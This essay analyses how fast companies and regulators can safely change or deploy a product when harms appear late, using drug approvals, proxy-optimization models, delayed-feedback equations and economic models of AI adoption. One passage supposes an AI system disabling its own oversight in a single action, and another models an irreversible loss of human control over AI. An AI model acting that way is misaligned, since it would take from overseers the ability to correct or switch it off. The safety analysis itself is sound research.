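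Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, stayed approved for 12 years on surrogate evidence that did not hold up. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011 because it appeared to reduce births before 37 weeks, which regulators expected to improve babies' health. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no effect on premature births or babies' health, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Patients with no other treatment may still be better off taking an uncertain drug now than waiting five years for a proven one.

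### Asking users again

A chatbot company can also get evidence sooner by asking users about answers they received earlier instead of waiting for complaints. This shortens accumulation and helps with attribution, because each reply refers to a particular conversation, but the harm itself still takes just as long to develop.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues propose longitudinal alignment, in which developers make such follow-up a regular part of evaluating AI. When their browser extension asks for a second rating, it shows the person the old exchange and asks whether that exchange influenced a decision. It also asks permission to share the person's browsing history from the time in between, which the person can refuse each time.

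The second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed, a mistake that an immediate rating would not have reflected.

Two days is still early for most of the relevant harms, and 69% of the conversations were about homework. To detect a harm that appears after eighteen months, a company would have to contact a random sample of users then, including people who had left, and know which versions each had used. It would also have to decide what to do when the ratings differ. The extension records both ratings without treating either as correct.

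### Heavier exposure and simulation

If a harm depends on how much people use a product, heavy users may show it first. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) gave about a million members a feed with ads as little as three posts apart instead of six. Daily users soon settled at a new rate of clicking on ads. People who had not visited in the previous month changed more slowly but eventually caught up, so the daily users' response was an early indication of theirs.

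This makes harm appear sooner only when more use can substitute for more time. Ten hours with a chatbot in one week may affect a friendship differently from ten hours spread over a year. Heavy users also differ from other people, so a company should assign the amount of use at random. Giving people more of something that may hurt them requires their informed consent. It is often easier to justify assigning some people to use less, as in the study of people who took a break from ChatGPT.

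Simulation could shorten every part of the lag, since nobody has to wait for a real person to change. But a simulation contains only the causes its builders put in, so they must already know roughly how the harm comes about. Hindsight simulation has the same limit. A more modest use is to add an invented harm to old user records and see how long the company's monitoring takes to find it, which would expose gaps in the monitoring before a real harm did.

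### When the surrogate becomes the target

A surrogate can predict well until someone starts optimizing it. Sigerson and colleagues describe how this might happen with engagement. Suppose that in past tests, a 1% rise in visits on day 7 went with a 0.5% rise on day 60. A team then sends everyone a notification on day 7 and gets 10% more visits. The old relation predicts a 5% gain on day 60, but the product is no more useful, and some users may leave because the notifications annoy them.

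Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict purchases when ads are informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people who have no interest in buying. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error, though an optimizer could learn to raise that too.

A surrogate can fail in this way without anyone cheating. Companies that search for compounds to suppress extra heartbeats will select any that work, including compounds that are dangerous for another reason. The Netflix results are also weaker evidence here than they first appear, because engineers thought of the changes and the early prediction was used only to judge them afterwards. A model trained directly on such a prediction could find behaviour unlike anything in the records the prediction was based on.

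Optimizing a surrogate can work. Spotify ranked podcasts by predicted listening, and actual listening rose. It probably helped that 60-day results kept arriving to correct the forecasts and that the system could only choose among existing podcasts. A chatbot can write almost anything, so training has many more ways to raise a predicted wellbeing score without improving anyone's wellbeing. The results needed to correct those predictions might also take years to arrive.

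A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some early measures out of training and using them only as checks. It can also compare each prediction with the late result once it arrives, and stop relying on the surrogate if the two diverge. Both precautions require some people to stay on a known version until the late result is available.

### Delays that remain

A company can recruit more people, question them directly and assign versions at random, all within a few months. These steps would have removed most of the delay for rofecoxib, where a difference in blood pressure appeared within about four weeks. They help much less when the harm takes years to emerge, as with a slow cancer or an effect on how a child develops.

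Tests of children can miss effects that matter later. Raj Chetty and other economists found in 2011 that the benefit of a better kindergarten class largely disappeared from test scores within a few years but reappeared in adult earnings. The better class had probably also improved skills such as effort and self-control, which the tests didn't measure. Anyone who used scores from later grades as a surrogate would have concluded that the class made almost no difference.

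Researchers can't yet build a good surrogate index for such effects of chatbots, because nobody has grown up with a capable chatbot and reached middle age. Records of children who grew up with television or social media could substitute for the missing data only if the same early signs led to the same adult outcomes. Researchers can still measure language, sleep and friendships after a year or two, and a bad result would be reason enough to act. But a good result at age eight would be much weaker evidence about the same person's relationships at thirty.

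## Calculating a safe speed

Once a company has shortened the detection lag as far as it can, it can estimate how fast to change its product. The basic calculation divides the amount the product can change while a proxy remains a good guide by the time it takes to learn about harm. If the proxy will stay a good guide for the next 12 units of change, and the company learns about harm after six months, it should change the product by less than 2 units a month. Both the amount and the time are hard to estimate.

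### A proxy that names only some of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system a proxy that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for a limited resource, so the system eventually has to lower one to raise another.

The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community wellbeing (D). Total utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents as A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, and the designers use only A and B in the proxy.

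Suppose the recommender starts as a simple chronological feed, with A = B = 1 and C = D = 7, for a total of 16. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is A + B and the system changes each pair evenly, it will pass that state, because it can still raise A and B by lowering C and D. It stops only when C and D are zero and A and B are about 7.07 each. The total is then 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

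The same reasoning applies to any proxy that leaves something out. As long as an unnamed attribute is above its minimum, the system can lower it a little and use the freed resource to raise a named one. So if the system settles anywhere, every unnamed attribute is at its minimum. That might be a small price, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can outweigh any gain under these assumptions:

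- The designer always prefers more of each attribute.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can ensure this.
- At least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. (In the recommender example, the damage stops at 14.1.)
- The system eventually raises the proxy as far as it can go, and nobody changes the proxy along the way.

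Because of the last assumption, a slower system with a fixed proxy reaches the same bad state, only later.

Neth objects that the model covers only proxies that omit attributes. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, therefore studied proxies that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant using a proxy that counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but with the wrong weights the system may sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the recommender example, a proxy that counts A and B three times as much as C and D leads to a total of 17.9, which is better than leaving C and D out but well short of 20. Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful proxies of this kind can exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

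Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, find a similar peak when they vary an AI system's capability. Under their conditions, a very capable system with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. With the right limit on its capability, the system produces valuable outcomes. Because the limit restricts how far the system can go, it could work even if nobody ever corrected the goal.

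### How far a system can move between reviews

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a designer who reviews the system at regular intervals of length δ. At each review, the designer can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

Reviews alone can't guarantee that the system avoids harm. In the worst case, it destroys a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first review, so a designer who wants to rule out any loss must switch it off immediately. To get a more useful result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient system, which lowers the attributes the proxy omits only as much as raising the proxy requires. A real update might not be efficient, since a software bug can make users' experience worse without raising revenue.

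With an efficient system, the designer should name the attributes that currently matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by *sensitivity*, roughly how much utility the designer gains by spending slightly more of the resource on an attribute. In the recommender example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for A and B but only about 0.07 for C and D, so A + B is a good proxy at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and any further move toward A and B lowers total utility.

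Proposition 4 of the paper turns this into a speed condition. If the system always moves more slowly than ε, it travels less than εδ between reviews. Now draw a ball of radius εδ around the current state. If the proxy is a good guide everywhere in that ball, meaning that any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises total utility, then the system is guaranteed to improve matters before the next review. If the proxy is good out to a distance r, the condition is

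ε ≤ r / δ

In the recommender example, the trade turns bad only once A or B catches up with C or D. The nearest point where that happens is 6/√2, or about 4.2 units, from the start. With a review every three months, the recommender can therefore safely start at up to 1.4 units a month. By the time A and B have reached 4, C and D have fallen to 5.8, and the nearest such point is only 1.3 units away. The speed limit is then 0.43 units a month, and it falls to zero at the best state. A company that kept one speed throughout would move more slowly than necessary at first or too fast near the end.

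*Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the paper's supplement, describes the condition as requiring that the system not change the world too quickly for people to react. But the proposition guarantees only that utility rises from each review to the next, not by how much. It also assumes that the designer can see the current state of every attribute at each review, which a company cannot do when harm is slow to appear. To use the condition for late harm, the company should add the detection lag to the review interval. If it reviews its app every week using wellbeing data that are 78 weeks old, the time in the formula is 79 weeks.

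A designer could avoid the problem by making the system hold every unnamed attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy was a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this restriction, combined with regular reviews and a suitable choice of proxies, leads to the best state. They acknowledge that such a system would be hard to build because it would have to protect many things nobody had listed.

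### The cost of stopping late

Suppose the company doesn't calculate a distance and simply keeps raising A + B until late evidence shows that total utility has started to fall. It is easiest to describe the recommender's position by an angle θ:

A = B = √50 · sin θ

C = D = √50 · cos θ

The squares still add up to 100, and total utility is 20 · cos(θ − 45°). The recommender starts at about 8.1°, reaches its best state at 45°, and would end at 90°.

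With a three-month lag, a company that moves 10° a month passes the peak after 3.7 months but doesn't find out until month 6.7. It stops at 75°, where total utility is 17.3. During those three months the proxy rose from 10 to 13.7, so the company's own figures would have looked excellent. At 2° a month, it goes only 6° past the peak and stops where total utility is 19.9, but it takes 18.4 months to reach the peak.

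| Speed per month | Months to reach the peak | Final utility with a 3-month lag | Final utility with an 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 3.7 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| 5° | 7.4 | 19.3 | 14.1 |
| 2° | 18.4 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| 0.7° | 52.7 | 20.0 | 19.5 |

With an eighteen-month lag, even 2° a month throws away nearly all the improvement over the starting total of 16.

For small overshoots, the loss in this example is about 10 × (speed × lag)², with the angle in radians. The curve is almost flat at the top, so a slight overshoot loses very little, but doubling the overshoot makes the loss about four times as large. The same square law holds near any smooth peak, although the number 10 will differ. Halving the lag reduces the loss as much as halving the speed, without delaying when the company reaches the peak.

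These figures assume that the company stops where it is when the evidence arrives. In that case, with a three-month lag, the slow company's accumulated utility overtakes the fast one's after about 13 months. But if the fast company can return to the peak at the same 10° a month, it gets there before month 10, while the slow company is still climbing, and the slow company never catches up. So if a company can undo everything that went wrong, moving fast and turning back may be better than moving slowly. The case for a low speed is stronger when restoring the old settings would not restore what people had lost, such as a skill or a friendship.

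### Correcting too hard on old evidence

A company can also do harm by reacting too strongly to late evidence. Suppose users have become too dependent on a chatbot, and each month the company makes the chatbot more distant in proportion to the dependence it measures. If the measurements are eighteen months old, the company will keep making the chatbot more distant long after the problem has gone. Eventually it will see that the chatbot is too distant and overcorrect in the other direction.

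The simplest equation for this is

x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

Here x is the distance from the ideal, τ is the lag, and k is the fraction of the measured error that the company corrects per unit of time. The result depends on the product kτ, as Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, explains using units of time in which k is 1:

- If kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the error can shrink to zero without changing sign.
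- If kτ is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the company overshoots repeatedly, but by less each time.
- If kτ is above π/2, the swings grow without limit.

We can find the upper limit by trying a solution of the form x = e^(λt), which gives λ = −k · e^(−λτ). At the limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink, so λ is purely imaginary and can be written iω. The real part of the equation then requires cos(ωτ) = 0, which first happens when ωτ = π/2. The imaginary part requires ω = k · sin(ωτ), which equals k at that point, so the upper limit is kτ = π/2. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) uses this derivation to study growing roots, where the response is also delayed.

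With an eighteen-month lag, the company can correct about 2% of the measured error each month without oscillating. Above 8.7% a month, its corrections make the error grow over time. With a three-month lag, the limits are 12% and 52%.

Those limits assume that every effect takes the same time to appear. Haskovec also gives a stricter limit for exponentially distributed delays, where many effects appear early and a few very late. To avoid oscillation, k times the average delay must then be at most 1/4. A company that knows only the average lag should therefore correct more cautiously than the simple formula suggests.

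Engineers face a similar problem when they train a neural network on many computers at once. In gradient descent, they repeatedly adjust the network in the direction that reduces its error. If one computer is slow, its adjustment may be based on a version of the network that the others have already changed. Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, calculated the largest step that remains stable when each adjustment arrives τ updates late:

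step size × curvature = 2 · sin(π / (4τ + 2)) ≈ π / (2τ + 1)

The curvature measures how sharply the error rises on either side of its minimum. The limit is 2 without a delay, 1 with a delay of one update, and about 0.12 with a delay of thirteen. The advice app has a delay of thirteen updates, so its largest stable step is about one-seventeenth of what it would be with no delay. Avoiding oscillation requires even smaller steps. With a delay of one update, the limit for avoiding oscillation is 1/4, according to *On oscillation of difference equations with continuous time and variable delays* (2019).

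Giladi and colleagues tested their formula by training an image-recognition network until it settled, adding a delay, and raising the step size until the network moved away from its solution. As predicted, the largest stable step was inversely proportional to the delay. The inverse relation is a reasonable first guess for a product manager, who shouldn't take one-seventeenth literally because the test used a neural network rather than an app's users.

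During the lag, a company can keep making small changes to its product or make one change and wait. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro, 2018) shows that without random noise, the guarantee for continual small steps is no better than for taking one step and waiting out the delay. When the measurements are noisy, continual steps average out the noise, and the delay eventually makes almost no difference to the final result. However, this analysis covers only how close the final version comes to the best one. People have to live with every version of a chatbot in between, and continual changes also make it harder to trace any harm to a cause.

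When signals have different delays, the longest delay can limit how fast training can safely go. *Faster Stochastic Optimization with Arbitrary Delays via Asynchronous Mini-Batching* (2024) proves this for basic gradient descent with a fixed step size, even if the average delay is much shorter. *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning* (2022) shows that engineers can avoid this limit by shrinking or discarding the adjustments that arrive latest, and that discarding them at most halves the speed of training. This works because the remaining adjustments contain enough information to train the network. That reasoning doesn't justify a company discarding evidence of slow harm, because its clicks and ratings may contain no trace of that harm.

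### Exposure that grows during the lag

An unchanged product can also become more dangerous as more people use it. If the number of users doubles every d months and harm takes τ months to show, the number of users grows by a factor of 2^(τ/d) in the meantime. If the doubling time is six months and the harm takes five years to show, the number of users doubles ten times, growing by a factor of 1,024.

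Suppose an app has 1,000 users at launch and harms one in ten users five years after they start using it. When the first 100 cases appear, the app has 1,024,000 users. If the harm is inevitable once someone has started using the app, about 102,000 more people will be harmed even if the company shuts it down that day.

The overall complaint rate would also look reassuring, because the 100 cases amount to about one in 10,000 current users. Almost everyone else joined too recently to show any harm. The company would find the true rate of one in ten only by looking separately at people who joined in the first month.

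To limit growth to tenfold during a five-year lag, the company could let the number of users double no more than once about every eighteen months. Shortening the lag has a much larger effect here than in the overshoot example. If the company can detect the harm after one year, the number of users grows only fourfold in that time, even if it doubles every six months.

Real growth slows as a product runs out of new users, and a chatbot as widely used as ChatGPT cannot grow a thousandfold. Most of the exposure to such a product has already happened, so limiting new users would do little. The company would instead need to limit how much each update changes.

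### Christiano's low-stakes condition

All these calculations work only if people can correct an error before it does much damage. In the essay *Low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such situations low-stakes. In them, no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

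More formally, let ρ be the most that one decision can change the expected outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. Let n be the latency, or the number of decisions the system makes before training can take account of an earlier one. Errors can then do up to ρn of damage before anyone corrects them. Over T decisions, the goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to grow no faster than

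ρ · n · √T

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps learning. But the goal is useful only if ρn is small compared with everything at stake. A chatbot company can reduce ρ by keeping the system away from decisions with serious consequences, and n by retraining sooner or letting fewer people use the system until the evidence arrives.

Retraining sooner does not help with a harm that takes eighteen months to show, because the new data do not yet include it. The essay acknowledges that feedback on some decisions may take years. It suggests aiming for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, since no one could guarantee this for every possible course of events.

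Low-stakes decisions can still add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. If people there don't understand what the steps are doing, things can gradually get worse until the damage is enormous.

### Where the calculations fail

The lag is usually the least certain number. In the recommender example, a company that moves 2° a month will lose about 0.1 of a unit of utility if the lag is three months, as it expects, but 0.4 if the lag is six months. Calculating the loss for a range of plausible lags, then revising the speed as evidence comes in, would be safer than relying on a single best guess. Koh and Sanguanmoo offer some support for this approach by proving that a speed limit that changes with the evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator doesn't know how a company learns about its technology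 or what it wants.

The formulas also assume that someone measures the harm. If the company in the overshoot example never learned that diversity and wellbeing had fallen, the recommender would reach 14.1 at any speed.

The square law assumes a smooth peak, so it doesn't account for sudden thresholds. Suppose the recommender's community collapses permanently once wellbeing drops below 4.5. The company that moves 2° a month stops when wellbeing is at 4.45, which is too late, even though the smooth calculation puts its loss at only 0.1. A company can't rule out a threshold by checking that its proxy has been accurate almost everywhere so far. Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy can match people's values arbitrarily closely in nearly all situations and still be highest in the worst one, although they consider their example of such a proxy unnatural. If a threshold is plausible, the company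 needs to stop well before it, with enough margin to cover the whole lag.

A single irreversible step can make pacing useless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition requires that the designer can still change the proxy or switch the system off at the next review. An AI system that disabled its own oversight could remove that option in one action, however slowly it had changed until then. Bumpers, a 2025 plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, depends on the assumption that if an early, broadly capable AI system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, developers can probably detect this with known techniques before the harm occurs. If that assumption is wrong, optimizing more slowly won't make up for it.

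The "slowest feedback signal" should not cover every conceivable harm, because some effects of a product may take fifty years to appear and others may never appear. If a company waited for all of them, the lag in the formula would be infinite and the allowed speed would be zero. It should pace itself to the slowest harm worth guarding against. Whether a harm is worth guarding against depends on how serious it would be, how many people it could affect, whether anyone could undo it, and whether there is a plausible way for it to happen.

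Even a plausible harm can appear too late for this method to be practical. Suppose a recommender might affect how children form relationships as adults, and the evidence would take fifteen years to appear. To keep the overshoot as small as in the last row of the table, the company would have to move at 0.07° a month and would take about 44 years to reach the peak. It would make more sense to keep children on a version that rarely changes, or off the product altogether, and to set the speed for adults by harms that appear within a year or two.

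## Deciding whether to wait or to learn by deploying

Slowing down is worthwhile only if it gives useful evidence time to arrive. A company can find a harm before launch if a laboratory test would reveal it. But when the harm appears only once many people use the product, delaying the launch also delays the evidence, and people go without the benefits in the meantime. Economists have modelled both situations, mainly to decide how fast society should adopt AI, and they reach opposite conclusions because they assume different things about how people learn.

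### When time alone brings evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"), in which case some of the industries that have switched can't switch back.

Each year without a disaster is good news. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet, and let λ be the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were coming. Then

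μ′(t) = −λ · μ · (1 − μ)

The odds of disaster, μ/(1 − μ), shrink by the same proportion every year. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8%, and after 40 years it is about 3%. The equation doesn't include the number of industries that have adopted the technology, so society learns just as fast if nobody uses it.

An industry should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology is equally useful in every industry, the condition is

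Q_N − Q_O > μ · λ · η · [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) · Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the yearly outputs of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. D is the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of the new technology's output, η is the probability that the industry can't switch back, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain. On the right, μλ is the chance of a disaster this year, and the brackets contain what an industry that can't switch back would lose from then on.

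Since μ falls over time, adoption should be gradual, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times output, half of the industries that have switched cannot switch back, the discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

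Faster growth in a technology can warrant slower adoption for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's power, so getting stuck with a fast-growing technology is worse. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of them.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the assumption that the damage keeps growing forever, and few products do harm like this. A permanent loss counts as about 71 times the first year's damage when growth is 2.6%, but 500 times when growth is 3.8%, because 3.8% is so close to the discount rate. The condition also implies that the faster technology should start spreading sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because its early gains are larger. When the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, Acemoglu and Lensman find the opposite, that faster growth calls for faster adoption.

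Their case for regulation depends less on these numbers. Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and the industries that could hurt society most may be among the first. A uniform tax would delay adoption without changing that order. A regulator could change the order by banning the most dangerous uses until the risk is low enough.

### When only use brings evidence

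Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people can learn about the harm only if the technology is used. Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, says that misinformation, job losses and disruption in schools are hard to assess in any other way.

In the model, a regulator decides whether to allow the technology in each of two periods. Suppose the technology brings a benefit b of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage d of 4 per period. The discount factor δ is 0.9, so results in the second period count for 90% as much. Let μ now be the probability that the technology is harmful. If the regulator can't learn anything, it should allow the technology only when the benefit exceeds the expected damage, that is, when μ is below b/d = 0.25.

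Now suppose that full adoption in the first period reveals any harm, and that the regulator can withdraw the technology before the second. The expected value of adopting is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing if the technology proves safe. The total is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9 / 4.9 ≈ 0.39

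Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the threshold to 0.61, but deriving the threshold from the draft's own payoff gives a plus sign. If μ is 0.3, the first period loses 0.2 on average, but the chance to continue is worth 0.63, so the regulator should adopt. In the journal version, Gans (2025) likewise concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

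If adoption is permanent, the regulator has to be more careful. With the same numbers, full adoption is best under Gans's payoffs only when μ is below about 0.15. Between 0.15 and about 0.29, the regulator should allow partial adoption, which provides some evidence while limiting how much of the economy is permanently committed.

In Gans's model, the signal always arrives before the second decision. The paper doesn't consider a later signal, but the model is easy to extend to one. If the harm appears only after the second decision, the regulator learns nothing from the first period in time to use it, and the threshold returns to 0.25. At a probability of 0.3, adopting in both periods is now worth 1.9 × (−0.2) = −0.38, so the regulator should refuse the technology it should have accepted when the signal came earlier.

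| How the regulator learns | Adopt in the first period if μ is below | Decision at μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| It can't learn | 0.25 | Refuse |
| From use, before the second decision; adoption is reversible | 0.39 | Adopt |
| From use, before the second decision; adoption is permanent | 0.15 for full adoption, about 0.29 for partial | Refuse |
| From use, but only after the second decision | 0.25 | Refuse |
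| From a conclusive laboratory test in the first period; adoption is reversible | 0.25 | Wait for the test |

The late signal is useless here only because the model ends after two periods. If the technology could stay in use indefinitely and the signal took k periods, the regulator should adopt when

μ < b / [(1 − δᵏ)d + δᵏb]

The threshold is 0.77 for a lag of one period, 0.34 for ten and 0.28 for twenty. A long lag therefore weakens the case for learning by deploying, but deploying may still be worth the risk if the product has a long future and the company can withdraw it.

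The model also assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts, so 1% adoption gives a 1% chance. That is too pessimistic about small trials of many products, because a company with 100 million users would have a million people in a 1% trial. If such a trial were certain to reveal the harm, then at a probability of 0.3 it would be worth 0.63, compared with 0.43 for full adoption. (Below 0.25, immediate full adoption would still be better, since the expected benefit in the first period then exceeds the expected damage.)

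Small trials miss harms that depend on how many people use a product. Gans points out that a new social media algorithm may look harmless at first but change behaviour more broadly after release. The two sides largely agree about harms that a trial can reveal. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the results to release or withdraw the system.

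### A speed limit for both kinds of learning

Many slow harms take both use and time to appear. A drug can't cause cancer in people who haven't taken it, and giving it to more people won't make the cancer develop sooner. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the evidence therefore depends on both how far a firm has scaled up a technology and how long it has waited.

In the model, the technology is either good or bad. Each period, the firm chooses how far to scale it up and can never scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may also ignore some of the harm to other people or gain more than society does if the technology succeeds.

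The regulator first works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then makes that path a ceiling for the firm, which can go as slowly as it likes, and revises the ceiling as evidence arrives.

The speed limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. No policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own choice, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Under the limit, the firm can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower. Since the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society, if it learns something that makes it slow down, a regulator who knew the same thing would slow down too. Society therefore does at least as well as if the regulator had been in charge.

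Some other policies offer the same guarantee, but the regulator would later want to change them. For example, if the regulator also promised the firm a reward for reaching the ceiling, it would later do better to cancel the reward, because a firm with private bad news would then be more likely to stop early. A policy is *time-consistent* if the regulator never has a reason to replace it later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the plain speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee.

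The proof assumes that the regulator can fully enforce the ceiling. It also assumes that more of a good technology is always better and more of a bad one always worse, which rules out a product that helps up to a point and then does harm, like the recommender in the overshoot example. If a company can easily withdraw its product, a limit designed for irreversible scaling may be too strict. A policy with the best worst case can also give up benefits in more likely cases. The theorem supports using a speed limit, but the regulator still has to work out what the limit should be.

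### Pausing early or late

A pause may also give people time to make a technology safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI developer that divides its computing power among serving customers, building more capable models and researching safety. The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. If development runs at full speed, the scenario ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task.

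Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). If development later resumes along the same path, each month of a short pause reduces the hazard by about

m · A − w

A is the hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard of running the current model for another month. At the start, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, while m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002. A month's pause therefore removes a net hazard of about 0.117. Later, less hazard remains for research to prevent and running the current model becomes more dangerous, so from about month 16, pausing does more harm than good.

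An early pause is therefore usually better in this scenario. If the developer pauses for a year at the start and uses the freed computing power for safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. A later pause can be better if research on early models teaches the developer little about later ones. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what the developer learns at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time to pause is then just after month 9, but the remaining risk is only slightly lower than with an immediate pause (27% rather than 30%).

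These percentages illustrate how the model works, but they are not good estimates of the danger. They come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If the research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger because each risky AI model stays in use for longer. In one of Gan's examples, limiting the computing power for capability research in that case raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

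Customers would also lose services. One policy spends a year entirely on safety research and then puts all spare computing power into safety until the end of the scenario. It gives up 13% of the value of services over five years, and all of it over the first two. If the regulator had stronger evidence that safety research worked, it could enforce the same limit on monthly risk with a loss of about 4% of the five-year value.

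For an ordinary product, the same reasoning favours pausing before most people start using it. A company that stops releasing new versions avoids the risks of further changes, but it still exposes people to whatever is wrong with the current version.

### What waiting costs

Drug approvals provide some of the clearest evidence that delay can do harm, because patients can die while waiting for an effective treatment. In 1992 Joseph Lau and colleagues pooled the trials of intravenous streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in heart attack patients. They added the trials in the order they had appeared, as researchers later did for rofecoxib. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients showed a significant reduction in deaths (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). Another 25 trials with more than 34,000 patients had appeared by 1988, and they barely changed the estimate.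 The FDA did not approve streptokinase for this use until 1987.

The decision was harder than it looks now, because individual trials disagreed and doctors rarely pooled results in 1973. But during those fourteen years, many patients went without a treatment that could have saved them. Combining the existing trials would have helped more than waiting for new ones.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. They estimated that faster access to drugs gave patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most 56,000.

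Both numbers are rough. The benefit is converted from estimated economic gains, and the loss leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings, which is the more common outcome. The law mainly shortened the time the FDA took to review finished applications. Patients lose the benefits of a drug during that time, while researchers may learn little more about its slow effects. Shortening a three-year trial to six months would also save time, but would lose evidence of late harm.

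How much evidence is worth waiting for also depends on how badly people need the product. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) compares the harm of approving an ineffective drug with the harm of rejecting an effective one. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. The paper calculates that the best figure is about 24 to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By the same logic, an AI system that diagnoses a deadly disease may deserve an earlier release than a slightly more entertaining chatbot with equally uncertain risks.

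Delaying a product can cause harm even when the product is imperfect. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) of the research organization RAND simulated different rules for allowing self-driving cars on the road. In nearly all of their scenarios, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more. But crashes reveal driving faults quickly, and engineers can correct a fault in every car soon after finding it. The result is much weaker support for releasing a product whose main danger takes years to appear.

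In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that call premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. Those three years are good evidence about harms that appear within months, but much weaker evidence about how chatbots affect children who are still growing up.

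### Settling a particular case

A company or regulator deciding whether to wait or deploy needs to ask whether use reveals the harm, whether time alone reveals it, and whether anyone can undo adoption.

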